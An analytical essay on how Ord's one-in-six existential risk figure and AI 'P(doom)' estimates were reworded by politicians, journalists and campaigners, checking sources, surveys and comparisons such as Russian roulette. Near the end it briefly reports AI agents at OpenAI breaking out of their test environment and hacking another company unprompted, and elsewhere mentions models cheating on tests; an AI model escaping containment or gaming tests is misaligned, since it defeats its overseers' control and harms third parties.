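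### How far Ord's risk resembles a revolver

Anyone can check the odds of Russian roulette by opening the cylinder and counting, whereas Ord's one in six is his degree of belief. He gives it a margin of error of a factor of three either way, which is a range from one bullet in 18 chambers to three in six. Pummer's figure of one in 1,000, which a sceptic might prefer, is equivalent to one bullet in 1,000 chambers.

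Surviving a risk doesn't show how high it was. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, about the same as the chance of dying in five rounds of Russian roulette if the cylinder is spun before each pull. They add that it is probably too early to say what the chances were, and that we may never know.

A trigger pull also takes an instant, while Ord's estimate covers a century. If the risk is the same every year, a closer comparison would be a revolver with one bullet and about 550 chambers that someone spins and fires once a year for a hundred years. The total risk is the same, but people can learn between pulls, and they can stop.

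Over several centuries, the risk depends on whether the cylinder is spun again before each pull. Ord said on the podcast that humanity could survive only "a handful of centuries" at the present level of risk. At one in six per century, with a fresh spin each time, the chance of surviving six centuries is about 33%. Without fresh spins it would be zero, because the bullet must come up by the sixth pull. A reader who pictures the cylinder advancing one chamber at a time will therefore think that disaster is certain by a fixed date, which Ord's estimate does not imply.

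The bullet in Russian roulette kills the player, but an existential catastrophe might leave many people alive in a permanent dystopia. The image also turns a danger to humanity's future into a danger to the reader, who is unlikely to live through the whole century. If the risk is constant over the century, someone with 40 years left to live has about a 7% chance of being alive when such a catastrophe begins, and might survive it.

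The most serious difference is that a player who has spun the cylinder can choose only whether to fire, whereas governments can reduce the risk Ord describes. His figure depends on human choices. "Whether humanity survives this era is thus a choice humanity will make," Ord wrote in the introduction. On his estimates, a world that mostly ignored the danger would face a risk equivalent to playing with two bullets, and a determined effort could reduce the risk almost to zero.

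The image is still accurate in some important ways. It makes one in six feel like the substantial risk it is, even to people who would take a five-in-six chance of survival as good news. It also shows why people can't learn to avoid existential catastrophe by trial and error, since a player who loses can't try again. And it presents the danger as the result of human action. This fits Ord's estimates, where natural hazards make up very little of the total risk.

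### Understanding or alarm?

Rolling a six with a fair die has the same probability as being shot in one round of Russian roulette. A writer who only wanted readers to understand the size of Ord's risk could therefore use a die. Russian roulette adds the threat of death, which makes the comparison frightening.

Sandman, the risk communication consultant who analysed the car-crash comparison, would probably have expected the revolver to work better, since he thought fear did more than numbers to make people take a risk seriously. But his view was about whether people worry, and a reader frightened by the revolver might still misunderstand the estimate, believing that one in six was the chance of everyone dying in a nuclear war.

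An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group of readers the bare figure, another the image of a die and a third the image of a revolver. Each group would then be asked how likely the catastrophe was, what it consisted of, what period the estimate covered and how much it worried them. The questions about outcome and period are needed because a reader could easily remember "one in six" correctly and get both of those wrong. If the revolver increased only worry, it would be useful for campaigning but not much use for explaining.

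### AI companies and everyone else

By 2026 the image had entered the debate about AI companies. In an interview with the news agency AFP at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accused governments of letting private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026).

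Russell gave no probability in that sentence. A listener who took the comparison literally would think the risk was one in six, but Ord's estimate for AI alone was one in ten. Part of that estimate was a one-in-five chance that people lose control of their future once they have built something more intelligent than humanity. That chance is close to the odds with a real revolver. It also fits the image better than his total, which covers a century of assorted dangers, because particular people decide to build such a system, as a player decides to pull the trigger.

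NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* carried the AFP story in India. The headline left out Russell's "essentially" and applied his remark about governments to the arms race. It also put "Russian Roulette With Humanity" in quotation marks, although the article quotes him as saying "every human being on earth", which is more explicit about who is at risk.

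| Who used the image | What the bullet stands for | Odds | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2012 | A nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions | One or two in six | The Cold War |
| Hellman, *Rethinking National Security* | A third world war | Close to one in six | About 80 years |
| Lofthouse, 2020 | Humanity not getting through | About one in six | Next hundred years |
| Russell, 2026 | AI that endangers every human being | None given | None given |

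Players of ordinary Russian roulette risk only their own lives, but in Russell's version companies point the gun at everyone else, so the comparison is a complaint about consent as well as danger. Rees had made the same complaint about the Cold War when he asked what odds most European citizens would have accepted if anyone had sought their "informed consent". The Oxford headline lost the point about consent, because "we're all playing" implies that everybody is playing willingly.

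The companies may not be entirely free to stop either. According to Market Realist, Russell believes that the head of each leading AI company wants to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. He said some had told him this privately and others had said it in public. The claim is also convenient for chief executives, since it shifts responsibility to somebody else. But if it is true, a company that stopped alone would only leave the others to continue. Russell therefore wanted governments to act together, and Courthouse News reported his view that collective action could still bring the world back from the brink.

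The complaint about consent also depends on the odds. Governments let airlines expose people on the ground to risk without asking each of them, because the risk is tiny and flying is useful. Someone who put the risk from AI at one in a million might agree with Russell that nobody had consulted the public and still think governments were right to let the companies continue. Rees would object to letting them continue, since he has said that even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction is too high.

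## 2020 to 2026: "One in six" in parliaments and government speeches

Andrew Leigh, an Australian Labor politician and former economics professor, brought both Ord's estimate and the revolver comparison into politics. In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021), he argued that populism makes existential risks worse because populists distrust experts, weaken institutions and avoid international cooperation. Leigh wrote the book while in opposition. He is now Australia's Assistant Minister for Productivity, and he repeated the one-in-six estimate in a public lecture in May 2026.

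### Leigh's book

Leigh summarised the book in *What's the worst that could happen?* for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He gave Ord's estimate as a one in six chance of "a species-ending event in the next century" and compared it to playing Russian roulette once a century. If that risk continued for another millennium, he added, there would be a five in six chance that humans never reach the year 3000.

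The arithmetic is right if the risk stays constant, a condition Leigh stated with the words "If we keep it up". But Ord's figure includes disasters that some people would survive, so even on Leigh's assumption, the chance that humans reach the year 3000 would be higher than one in six.

Leigh was franker about the number's weaknesses when the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him on the podcast Mindscape. Carroll asked how anyone could come up with a figure like one in six. "These are heavily back of the envelope numbers," Leigh replied. He said they had "huge margins of error" and that the point was "it's bigger than you'd think". Carroll took this to mean a risk of around one in ten rather than one in 100,000, and Leigh agreed. That claim is more modest and easier to defend than one in six, although a sceptic who prefers one in 1,000 would still reject it.

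Leigh also gave Carroll a broader definition of existential risk than the one in his article, covering anything that would end humanity or "fundamentally alter the trajectory of the human project". To show how large one in six is, he compared it to a 90-year-old's chance of dying within a year. That comparison is about right, and it is less alarming than one to Russian roulette.

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, read the figure as a risk of extinction. In Australian Book Review's *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (2022), he wrote that there was a one in six chance that all human life would "go the way of dodos and dinosaurs". He called the numbers "knowledgeable guesstimates" but "certainly not incredible", and wanted both Leigh and Ord to explain the method better. He could not see how the separate risks combined to make one in six.

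Part of the answer is that Evans listed only four dangers: AI, engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Ord's estimates for those four add up to about 13%. Most of the rest of his one in six comes from dangers nobody has foreseen and from other new technologies, which Evans left out.

### The car crash again

The publisher's blurb for the 2024 paperback of Leigh's book presents a risk to humanity as a personal risk. It puts the odds that "a typical US resident will die from a catastrophic event" at 1 in 6, 15 times the risk of a fatal car crash and 31 times the risk of being murdered. The 2016 report on global catastrophic risks made a similar comparison, but used the Stern Review's modelling assumption instead of Ord's credence.

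A ratio of fifteen implies a crash risk of about 1 in 90, which is plausible for an American lifetime, but Ord's estimate covers a hundred years. If the yearly risk is constant, his estimate comes to about 13% over a 78-year life, or twelve times the crash risk. If only half of existential catastrophes killed everyone, the ratio for those would be about six. The blurb's ranking still holds after these corrections, provided that Ord's estimate is roughly right. If the risk is one in 1,000, a car crash is about eleven times more likely.

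A notice of the book from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia applies the same ratio of fifteen to "the typical Australian". The ratio can't be right for both countries, because Americans are more than twice as likely as Australians to die on the roads. The notice does make the comparison conditional, beginning with "If there's a one in six chance". When CSER, the Cambridge research centre, advertised Leigh's online talk there, *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, it gave no number and told readers only that they were more likely to die from a catastrophe than in a car crash.

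### A statistician's reply

Leigh used Ord's figure again in a speech in Melbourne in 2023. On 5 October, Steven Stern, a data scientist at Bond University in Queensland, published a response to the figure in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He is not the economist Nicholas Stern, whose review of climate policy used the 0.1%.

Stern quoted Ord's term, "existential catastrophe", but he also called Ord's table a list of "potential extinction events". The headline writer was therefore not solely responsible for the word "extinction" in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*.

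Stern's main point was that calibration, whether the probabilities are right, is different from discrimination, whether likelier events are ranked above less likely ones. Nobody can check the calibration of Ord's estimates, so Stern thought they were more useful as a ranking, with AI far above climate change and climate change far above asteroids.

Estimates can differ widely even where there is some evidence to count. Stern cited a 2022 calculation by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the history of impacts on the moon to put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is 1 in 1 million, 300 times higher. Ord also counts impacts that end civilisation for good but leave survivors, so the two estimates do not cover quite the same thing. Both are still far below Ord's figures for human-caused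 dangers.

Stern described Bayesian probabilities, or credences, as "a kind of ranking system". Most Bayesians would want more than a ranking from them, and a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic would need more.

He also suggested that one in six works well in a speech because one in 100 might seem small enough to ignore, while one in three might cause panic or sound like "apocalyptic raving". He had no experiment to support this. If he is right, Ord's estimate of one in three for a world that mostly ignores the danger would have been a less effective headline figure.

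### The minister's lecture

On 21 May 2026 Leigh gave the Giblin Lecture, an economics lecture at the University of Tasmania. The text, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), is on the Australian Treasury's website. Leigh argued that economists have neglected extinction, and that markets reward companies more for building dangerous technologies than for making them safe.

He began by defining extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act." In the next sentence he gave Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe". Ord has never given those odds for extinction alone.

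Leigh used more accurate terms later in the lecture. He allowed that a disaster might belong in the same category as extinction if it "permanently forecloses recovery". When he introduced his two case studies, he restated Ord's estimate as a 17 per cent chance of "an existential catastrophe". Someone who read the whole lecture could work out that the opening was wrong, but only by noticing that extinction and existential catastrophe mean different things. Leigh thanked Ord for comments on earlier drafts, but this doesn't show that Ord approved the opening sentence, since he may have read a different version or commented on other parts.

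Leigh used the number to get the audience's attention at the start of the lecture, and later to help justify his choice of AI and engineered pandemics as case studies. On Ord's estimates, those two account for about 13 of the 17 percentage points, or "around three-quarters" of the total, as Leigh put it. Choosing the two largest risks requires only a good ranking, but the three-quarters figure also depends on the size of Ord's estimate for AI. If the risk from AI were one in 100 instead of one in ten, the two together would make up less than half of the total.

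Leigh cited the economist Charles Jones, rather than the one in six estimate, on how much governments should spend. Some of Jones's calculations justify spending 1 per cent of GDP every year on reducing the existential risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones started from how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If someone would pay $5,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying, for example, economists put the value of a statistical life at $5 million. Multiplying a value of that size by the world's population makes even a small reduction in the risk of extinction worth a great deal.

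The lecture does include an equation into which someone could put Ord's figure:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

W is society's expected total welfare, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c_t) is the benefit people get from consumption at time t. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Leigh left the chance of extinction as an unknown. A constant risk of one in six per century would mean a yearly extinction risk of about 0.18%, nearly twice the rate in the Stern Review.

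Using Ord's estimate in this way would be a mistake, because S_t stays at 1 in a permanent dystopia, where people would still be alive and consuming, however miserably. Confusing extinction with existential catastrophe would therefore give the wrong answer here, even if the difference may seem a matter of wording in a speech.

Leigh discussed uncertainty at some length. He said that species-ending risks, unlike house fires, have no long run of data behind them, so policymakers might underestimate them. He did not add that they might also overestimate them, as Aird thought Ord might have, and he gave the figure of one in six at the start of the lecture with no margin of error.

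### Checking the citations

Leigh cited two works by Ord for the "one in six" figure. It appears in *The Precipice*, but *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, gives no overall estimate. In the talk, Ord repeated his figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which come to about 13%. He said that none of them had "moved that far", although the risk from climate change was down and the risk from nuclear war was up.

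The talk uses "1 in 6" only for the chance, on older estimates, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. Near the start, Ord also defined existential risk as including "other ways that humanity's entire potential could be permanently lost", which contradicts the definition Leigh attached to the number.

Leigh then said that "Surveys of experts have come up with similar figures", and cited a technical report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). The report estimates how many people will ever live. Its main result is about 10³⁰ lives, counting digital people, according to Newberry's longer abstract. Leigh cited it correctly for this later in the lecture. It is at best a second-hand source for the odds of extinction, and Leigh did not name the surveys or say what outcome they had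 measured.

He may have been thinking of the 2008 conference survey. Its median of 19% was for extinction, so it would fit Leigh's definition better than Ord's estimate does. But the survey would not be strong support, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose pandemic paper Leigh also cited, considered its estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable". Aird quoted that criticism in the post that introduced his collection, *Database of existential risk estimates*, and asked why people refer so often to one informal survey that was already 12 years old. He suspected that the survey had influenced his own choice of career, and expected people to keep relying on single sources in the same way.

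### From the lecture to the news

Zac de Silva, a reporter for the news agency AAP, previewed the lecture in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. He accurately quoted Leigh's definition of extinction together with the one-in-six figure, but left out the later passage about existential catastrophe. Country News, a regional news site, ran the same report.

Leigh shortened the claim further on local radio. In *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), a transcript on the Treasury's website, he said that "one estimate" put the chance of human extinction over the coming century at 1 in 6, but he did not name Ord. He also named "bioterrorism" as one of the two biggest risks, though Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics includes accidents and weapons made by governments.

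Goddard had asked whether Leigh was contradicting himself by lecturing on existential threats while the government was approving gas projects. Leigh defended the government's record on renewable energy, then said his talk was about "species-ending outcomes", not merely bad ones. His definition of extinction also helped him move on from an awkward question about climate change, which is one of the hazards in Ord's total.

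| Where Leigh or his publisher used it | What has a one in six chance | Source given | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute article | "A species-ending event" | Ord | Argument for paying attention |
| Mindscape interview | "The human project ends" | Ord | Explaining why he took up the subject |
| Paperback blurb, 2024 | A typical American dies in a catastrophe | None | Selling the book |
| Giblin Lecture, opening | Extinction without survivors | Ord, and surveys he did not name | Opening hook |
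| Giblin Lecture, before the case studies | Existential catastrophe | Ord | Choosing the case studies |
| ABC radio, 2026 | "Human extinction" | "One estimate" | Promoting the lecture |

### The House of Lords inquiry

Ord took the figure to the British parliament himself. In October 2020, the House of Lords had set up a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for national disasters. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord told the committee that he put the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. He referred members to an annex for the breakdown and used the figure to argue for spending on a list of recommendations, which he attached with their costs. He added that the UK would "by definition be unable to recover" from such a catastrophe.

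Rees, who had given the fifty-fifty estimate, sat on the committee that considered the one in six. CSER, which he had co-founded, sent evidence. The committee first asked witnesses what they understood by "extreme risk", and CSER's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* begins by defining and classifying such risks. Its abstract goes on to discuss how the risks interact and who suffers most from them, but gives no overall probability. Simon Beard, who had come to feel that it was sometimes best not to put numbers on these risks, gave evidence in person.

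The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), that December. According to the summary on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disasters, the committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting particular hazards and to build up a general ability to cope, because risks are becoming harder to predict. A single figure for total risk is not much use for this kind of planning, since it doesn't show officials what to stockpile or whom to train, although it might help them argue for a larger budget.

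When the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, the opening speech was about a failed forecast. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but they had expected influenza and thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, some 211,000 had died, according to Hansard (2023), the official record of parliament. Rees (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, began with "newly emergent mega-threats" and the world's fragile supply networks. Three years later, Lord Fairfax opened a debate on superintelligence with a warning from the head of MI5 (Hansard, 2026).

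*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing for British policymakers on CSER's website, correctly gives the outcome as existential catastrophe and the period as a hundred years. But it reports that Ord puts the likelihood "as high as one in six", which makes his best guess sound like an upper limit. His own margin of error runs up to about one in two. The briefing also quotes the government's promise to prepare for "low probability, catastrophic-impact events", although Ord, who advised the government, had told the Lords that extreme risks were not low in probability.

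### The United Nations and the United States

Ord said in his 2024 talk that a British prime minister had quoted his book at the United Nations. This was Boris Johnson, whose 2021 speech borrowed the book's comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent, which doesn't depend on the one-in-six estimate. Wiblin, introducing a later interview with Ord, linked the book to *Our Common Agenda*, the UN secretary-general's plan for his second term. He also listed the World Health Organization, the US National Intelligence Council and the British prime minister's office among the bodies that Ord had advised. This shows that Ord had access to officials, but not whether any of them used his estimate.

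John Hewson, a former leader of Australia's federal opposition, made another proposal to the UN, asking the secretary-general to create an office for preventing catastrophic risks. The reply was that Australia's representative should propose it to the General Assembly. The retired epidemiologist Bob Douglas reported this in The Canberra Times and wrote that Ord, Leigh and the science writer Julian Cribb agreed that the threat to human survival was "significant and measurable". Douglas gave no measurement, and Leigh's phrase "back of the envelope" describes the one in six estimate better.

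Ord's one-in-six total is awkward for American officials to use because US law defines existential risk as extinction only, while his total also includes catastrophes that leave people alive. RAND's 2024 assessment examines six kinds of hazard separately. Comparing Ord's figure with its findings would require converting the total to RAND's 30-year horizon and removing the catastrophes with survivors, for which Ord has not published a separate figure.

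### Did the figure change policy?

The best evidence of the estimate's influence concerns Leigh himself. He told Carroll that he was "not largely concerned with catastrophic risk" when he entered parliament in 2010. Ord's estimate, and what it would mean over a thousand years, made him feel that the subject got far too little attention. He later wrote a book about it and raised it as a minister.

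It is much harder to show an effect on what any government did. The Giblin Lecture recommends priorities, such as more attention to prevention, and Leigh said he was not advocating a single policy. De Silva's report notes that the Australian government had planned mandatory guardrails for AI, then backed away in favour of existing laws. Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who had argued for light-touch regulation. A politician can evidently believe that AI is the largest part of a one in six risk and still oppose regulating it heavily, perhaps because he expects other measures to work better.

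In Britain, the Lords committee received Ord's one-in-six estimate along with much other evidence, and the pandemic had already given the committee a strong reason to recommend better preparation. Even if the government had adopted every recommendation, nobody could say how much Ord's estimate had contributed.

Leigh's example of political success was asteroids. He told Carroll that NASA responded immediately to two Hollywood films about them in 1998 by setting up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office. That office dates from 2016, though NASA did open a smaller one to track nearby objects in 1998. Leigh thought the films' influence was probably an exception. The example also suggests that politicians do not act on risks in order of probability, since Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at one in a million.

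## 2022 to 2026: The same changes in figures for AI risk

People who work on artificial intelligence call their personal odds of an AI disaster P(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. It remained a half-joking term among insiders until 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, prominent researchers began warning the public, and journalists started asking them for their estimates.

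There is no agreed definition of "doom". Some people mean extinction, while others include any future in which humanity permanently loses control. Few give a time frame or say whether they are assuming that somebody builds AI more capable than humans. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on keeping AI under control, gave two figures that could each pass for his P(doom), depending on the definition: about 20% for an AI takeover, and about 50% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI.

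Similar figures can also refer to very different risks. Ord's one in ten for AI was the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At a constant rate, 10% in a century is about 0.1% a year and 10% in a decade is about 1% a year. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies about ten times the annual risk, and it covers only extinction, a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe.

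### Amodei's three wordings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has probably had his estimate of AI risk repeated more often than anyone else in the industry, though he has worded it differently each time.

*A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into three groups at a conference in July 2023. The first was bias and misinformation, which already existed. The second, a couple of years away, was people using better models to do harm in fields such as biology. The third was AI that acts on its own and is hard to stop, with existential risk at "the extreme end". Asked whether he was an optimist, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He didn't say which of the three groups "this" covered.

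By October, Amodei was giving a wider range for a more clearly defined outcome. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes him as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The remark probably comes from an interview published eleven days earlier, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". A disaster on that scale could kill everyone, but it could also be a war or collapse that billions survive.

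The third version came in September 2025, at a summit in Washington run by the news site Axios. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his P(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for outcomes in between. He had presumably divided all possible futures into good and bad to give a quick answer, and had not estimated the chance of one particular catastrophe.

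None of the three versions gives a time horizon or indicates whether Amodei was allowing for future safety work by his own company and others. Allowing for such work changed Ord's total by a factor of two.

### What reporters and a peer made of them

Axios defined P(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", so readers would naturally take the 25% to mean that. It also reported that Amodei had given 25% before, but his earlier estimate was a range of 10% to 25%.

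Other outlets described the bad outcome in their own terms. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it "a society-ending disaster" and compared the odds to those of a car with a one in four chance of exploding "every time you turned the key". The comparison turns a single risk into a repeated one. The driver of such a car would have about a 6% chance of surviving ten journeys, whereas Amodei gave humanity a single 75% chance of things going very well.

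The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the 25% to job losses and security risks. Amodei had talked about jobs and about models that cheat on tests in the same interview, but he thought large job losses were much more likely than that. He had predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. By the end of the article, the 25% was the chance of "AI dooming us all".

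Lord Fairfax, a British hereditary peer, cited the older range when he opened a short debate on superintelligence in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. He said that Anthropic's chief executive "has assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. He thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban.

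| Who | What has the stated chance | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "This will go wrong" | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| Amodei, October 2023 | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| TechRadar | "A society-ending disaster" | 25% |
| Windows Central, headline | Job losses and security risks | 25% |
| Lord Fairfax, January 2026 | AI "destroying humanity" | 10–25% |

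Fairfax copied the numbers correctly but changed the outcome they referred to, much as Rees's publishers had replaced "civilisation" with "species". His mistake is understandable, because Amodei had also signed a 2023 statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which several peers quoted that afternoon. But Amodei's odds of 10% to 25% were not for extinction. The speech doesn't show whether the wording was Fairfax's or ControlAI's.

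Nobody in the debate questioned the figure or offered another. One peer thanked ControlAI's advisers for briefings and said that, as far as he understood from them, no technical solution was in sight. Another doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and spoke instead about power cuts. In reply, the minister promised a "long-term, science-led approach" without mentioning the figure, which seems to have had no effect on the answer.

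### What the researchers answered

One executive's opinion is easy to dismiss, so campaigners have relied at least as much on surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the two best known, in 2022 and 2023.

For the first survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. The second survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

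Both surveys included a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would someday exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Smaller, randomly chosen groups then got one of several questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

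| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 162; 10% | 661; 10% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5% |

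The second and third rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts pointed this out in 2022 and suggested that the gap might be due to chance, since different people had answered the two questions, or that respondents might have found a specific story more plausible than a general one. The second explanation looks more likely now, because the gap reappeared in 2023 with more than four times as many answers.

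Adding a time limit to the question made little difference. Respondents asked about the next hundred years gave the same median as those given no limit, and their mean was only slightly lower, at 14.4% rather than 16.2%. They may have expected any disaster to come within the century, or they may simply have reacted to the word "extinction" and paid little attention to the rest of the question. The medians for extinction also stayed the same between the two surveys, even though the date by which respondents as a group saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

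Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. On the general question in 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it a 0% chance.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened a New York Times essay by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), the engineers stand for the respondents to the 2022 survey. According to the essay, "over 700 top academics and researchers" took part, and half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

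About 700 people replied to the survey, but only 162 answered the question that produced that result, and half of 162 is 81. The essay also left out that the question was about a failure to control AI. On the broader question, which is closer to the essay's wording, the median answer was 5%.

Retellings soon dropped the mention of disempowerment. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, quotes two versions that mention only extinction. One is from Harris's website, and the other is from Time magazine, where the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that half the researchers surveyed put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. By May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) was describing the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to", which suggests interviews, though the two men had read someone else's survey.

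Television coverage was somewhat more accurate. According to a summary of an American interview, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, nearly half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches the general question, where 48% of 559 respondents gave such an answer, but the summary omits the question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The presenter said, "Leave me at the gate!" after Raskin went on to tell the aeroplane story.

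Sundin, a Swedish writer who calls himself "the Angry Optimist", objected that the famous question had a response rate of 4% (162 out of 4,271). The objection is unfair because AI Impacts put the question to only some of the respondents, so most of the people who didn't answer it never saw it. A random sample of 162 is small but not useless. If the figure in the sample is 50%, the true share among people willing to take the survey is probably between 42% and 58%.

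The larger survey, in 2023, produced nearly the same result, with 51.4% of the 661 people who answered the control question giving 10% or more. The other two wordings about extinction gave lower shares, the lowest being 41.2%. Grace and colleagues describe these in one sentence as the shares who gave "greater than" 10%, and elsewhere as the shares who gave 10% or higher. Only the second can be right, because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The difference matters because 10% is a popular round number.

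"About half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance" is a fair summary of one wording out of three. A writer who shortens it to "half of AI researchers" has to assume that the 85% who didn't reply think much like the 15% who did. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and those people may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it obscured the topic in the invitation, paid people to take part and sent many reminders. Those measures should reduce the bias, though nobody can tell by how much.

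A more recent survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the talks began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Two other differences may also have affected the answers. The question added the condition that AI development goes on "unimpeded", and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

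### Is it an aeroplane?

Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician, called the comparison with an aeroplane "wildly misleading" the day after the essay appeared. He wrote that engineers base flight safety on physics and a long record of flights, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". He was right about the numbers, but passengers probably wouldn't be reassured to learn that engineers had no idea how to estimate the chance of a crash.

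Sundin objected that superintelligence didn't exist, so asking researchers about it in 2022 was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. This objection is much weaker now. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked another company without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI did not find out for days. Those agents were not superintelligent, but researchers asked about superintelligence today can picture the kind of machine in question.

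A simpler flaw in the image is that a passenger who stays at the gate loses only a holiday, while a world that refuses AI might lose new medicines. The essay itself mentions cures for cancer. Axios used a better version in September 2026, in which Boeing's head of safety tells you before take-off that "the next generation of aircraft" has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version places the danger in the future, as the researchers had, and attributes the estimate to one identifiable person.

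### Autumn 2026

That person was Hubinger. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds at over 10% within a decade. By the four-part check, this is the best-specified figure of its kind from anyone at a large AI company. It has an outcome and a horizon, and Hubinger made clear that it was his own view. About a day later, on 9 September, CNBC's headline included "killing all humans" and the 10% but left out the decade.

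Axios added that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years. It cited Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, for a 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk for up to 20%, and Amodei for 25%. As with Bostrom's 2006 list, the estimates aren't directly comparable. Amodei's is for things going badly rather than extinction specifically, and none of the three comes with a date.

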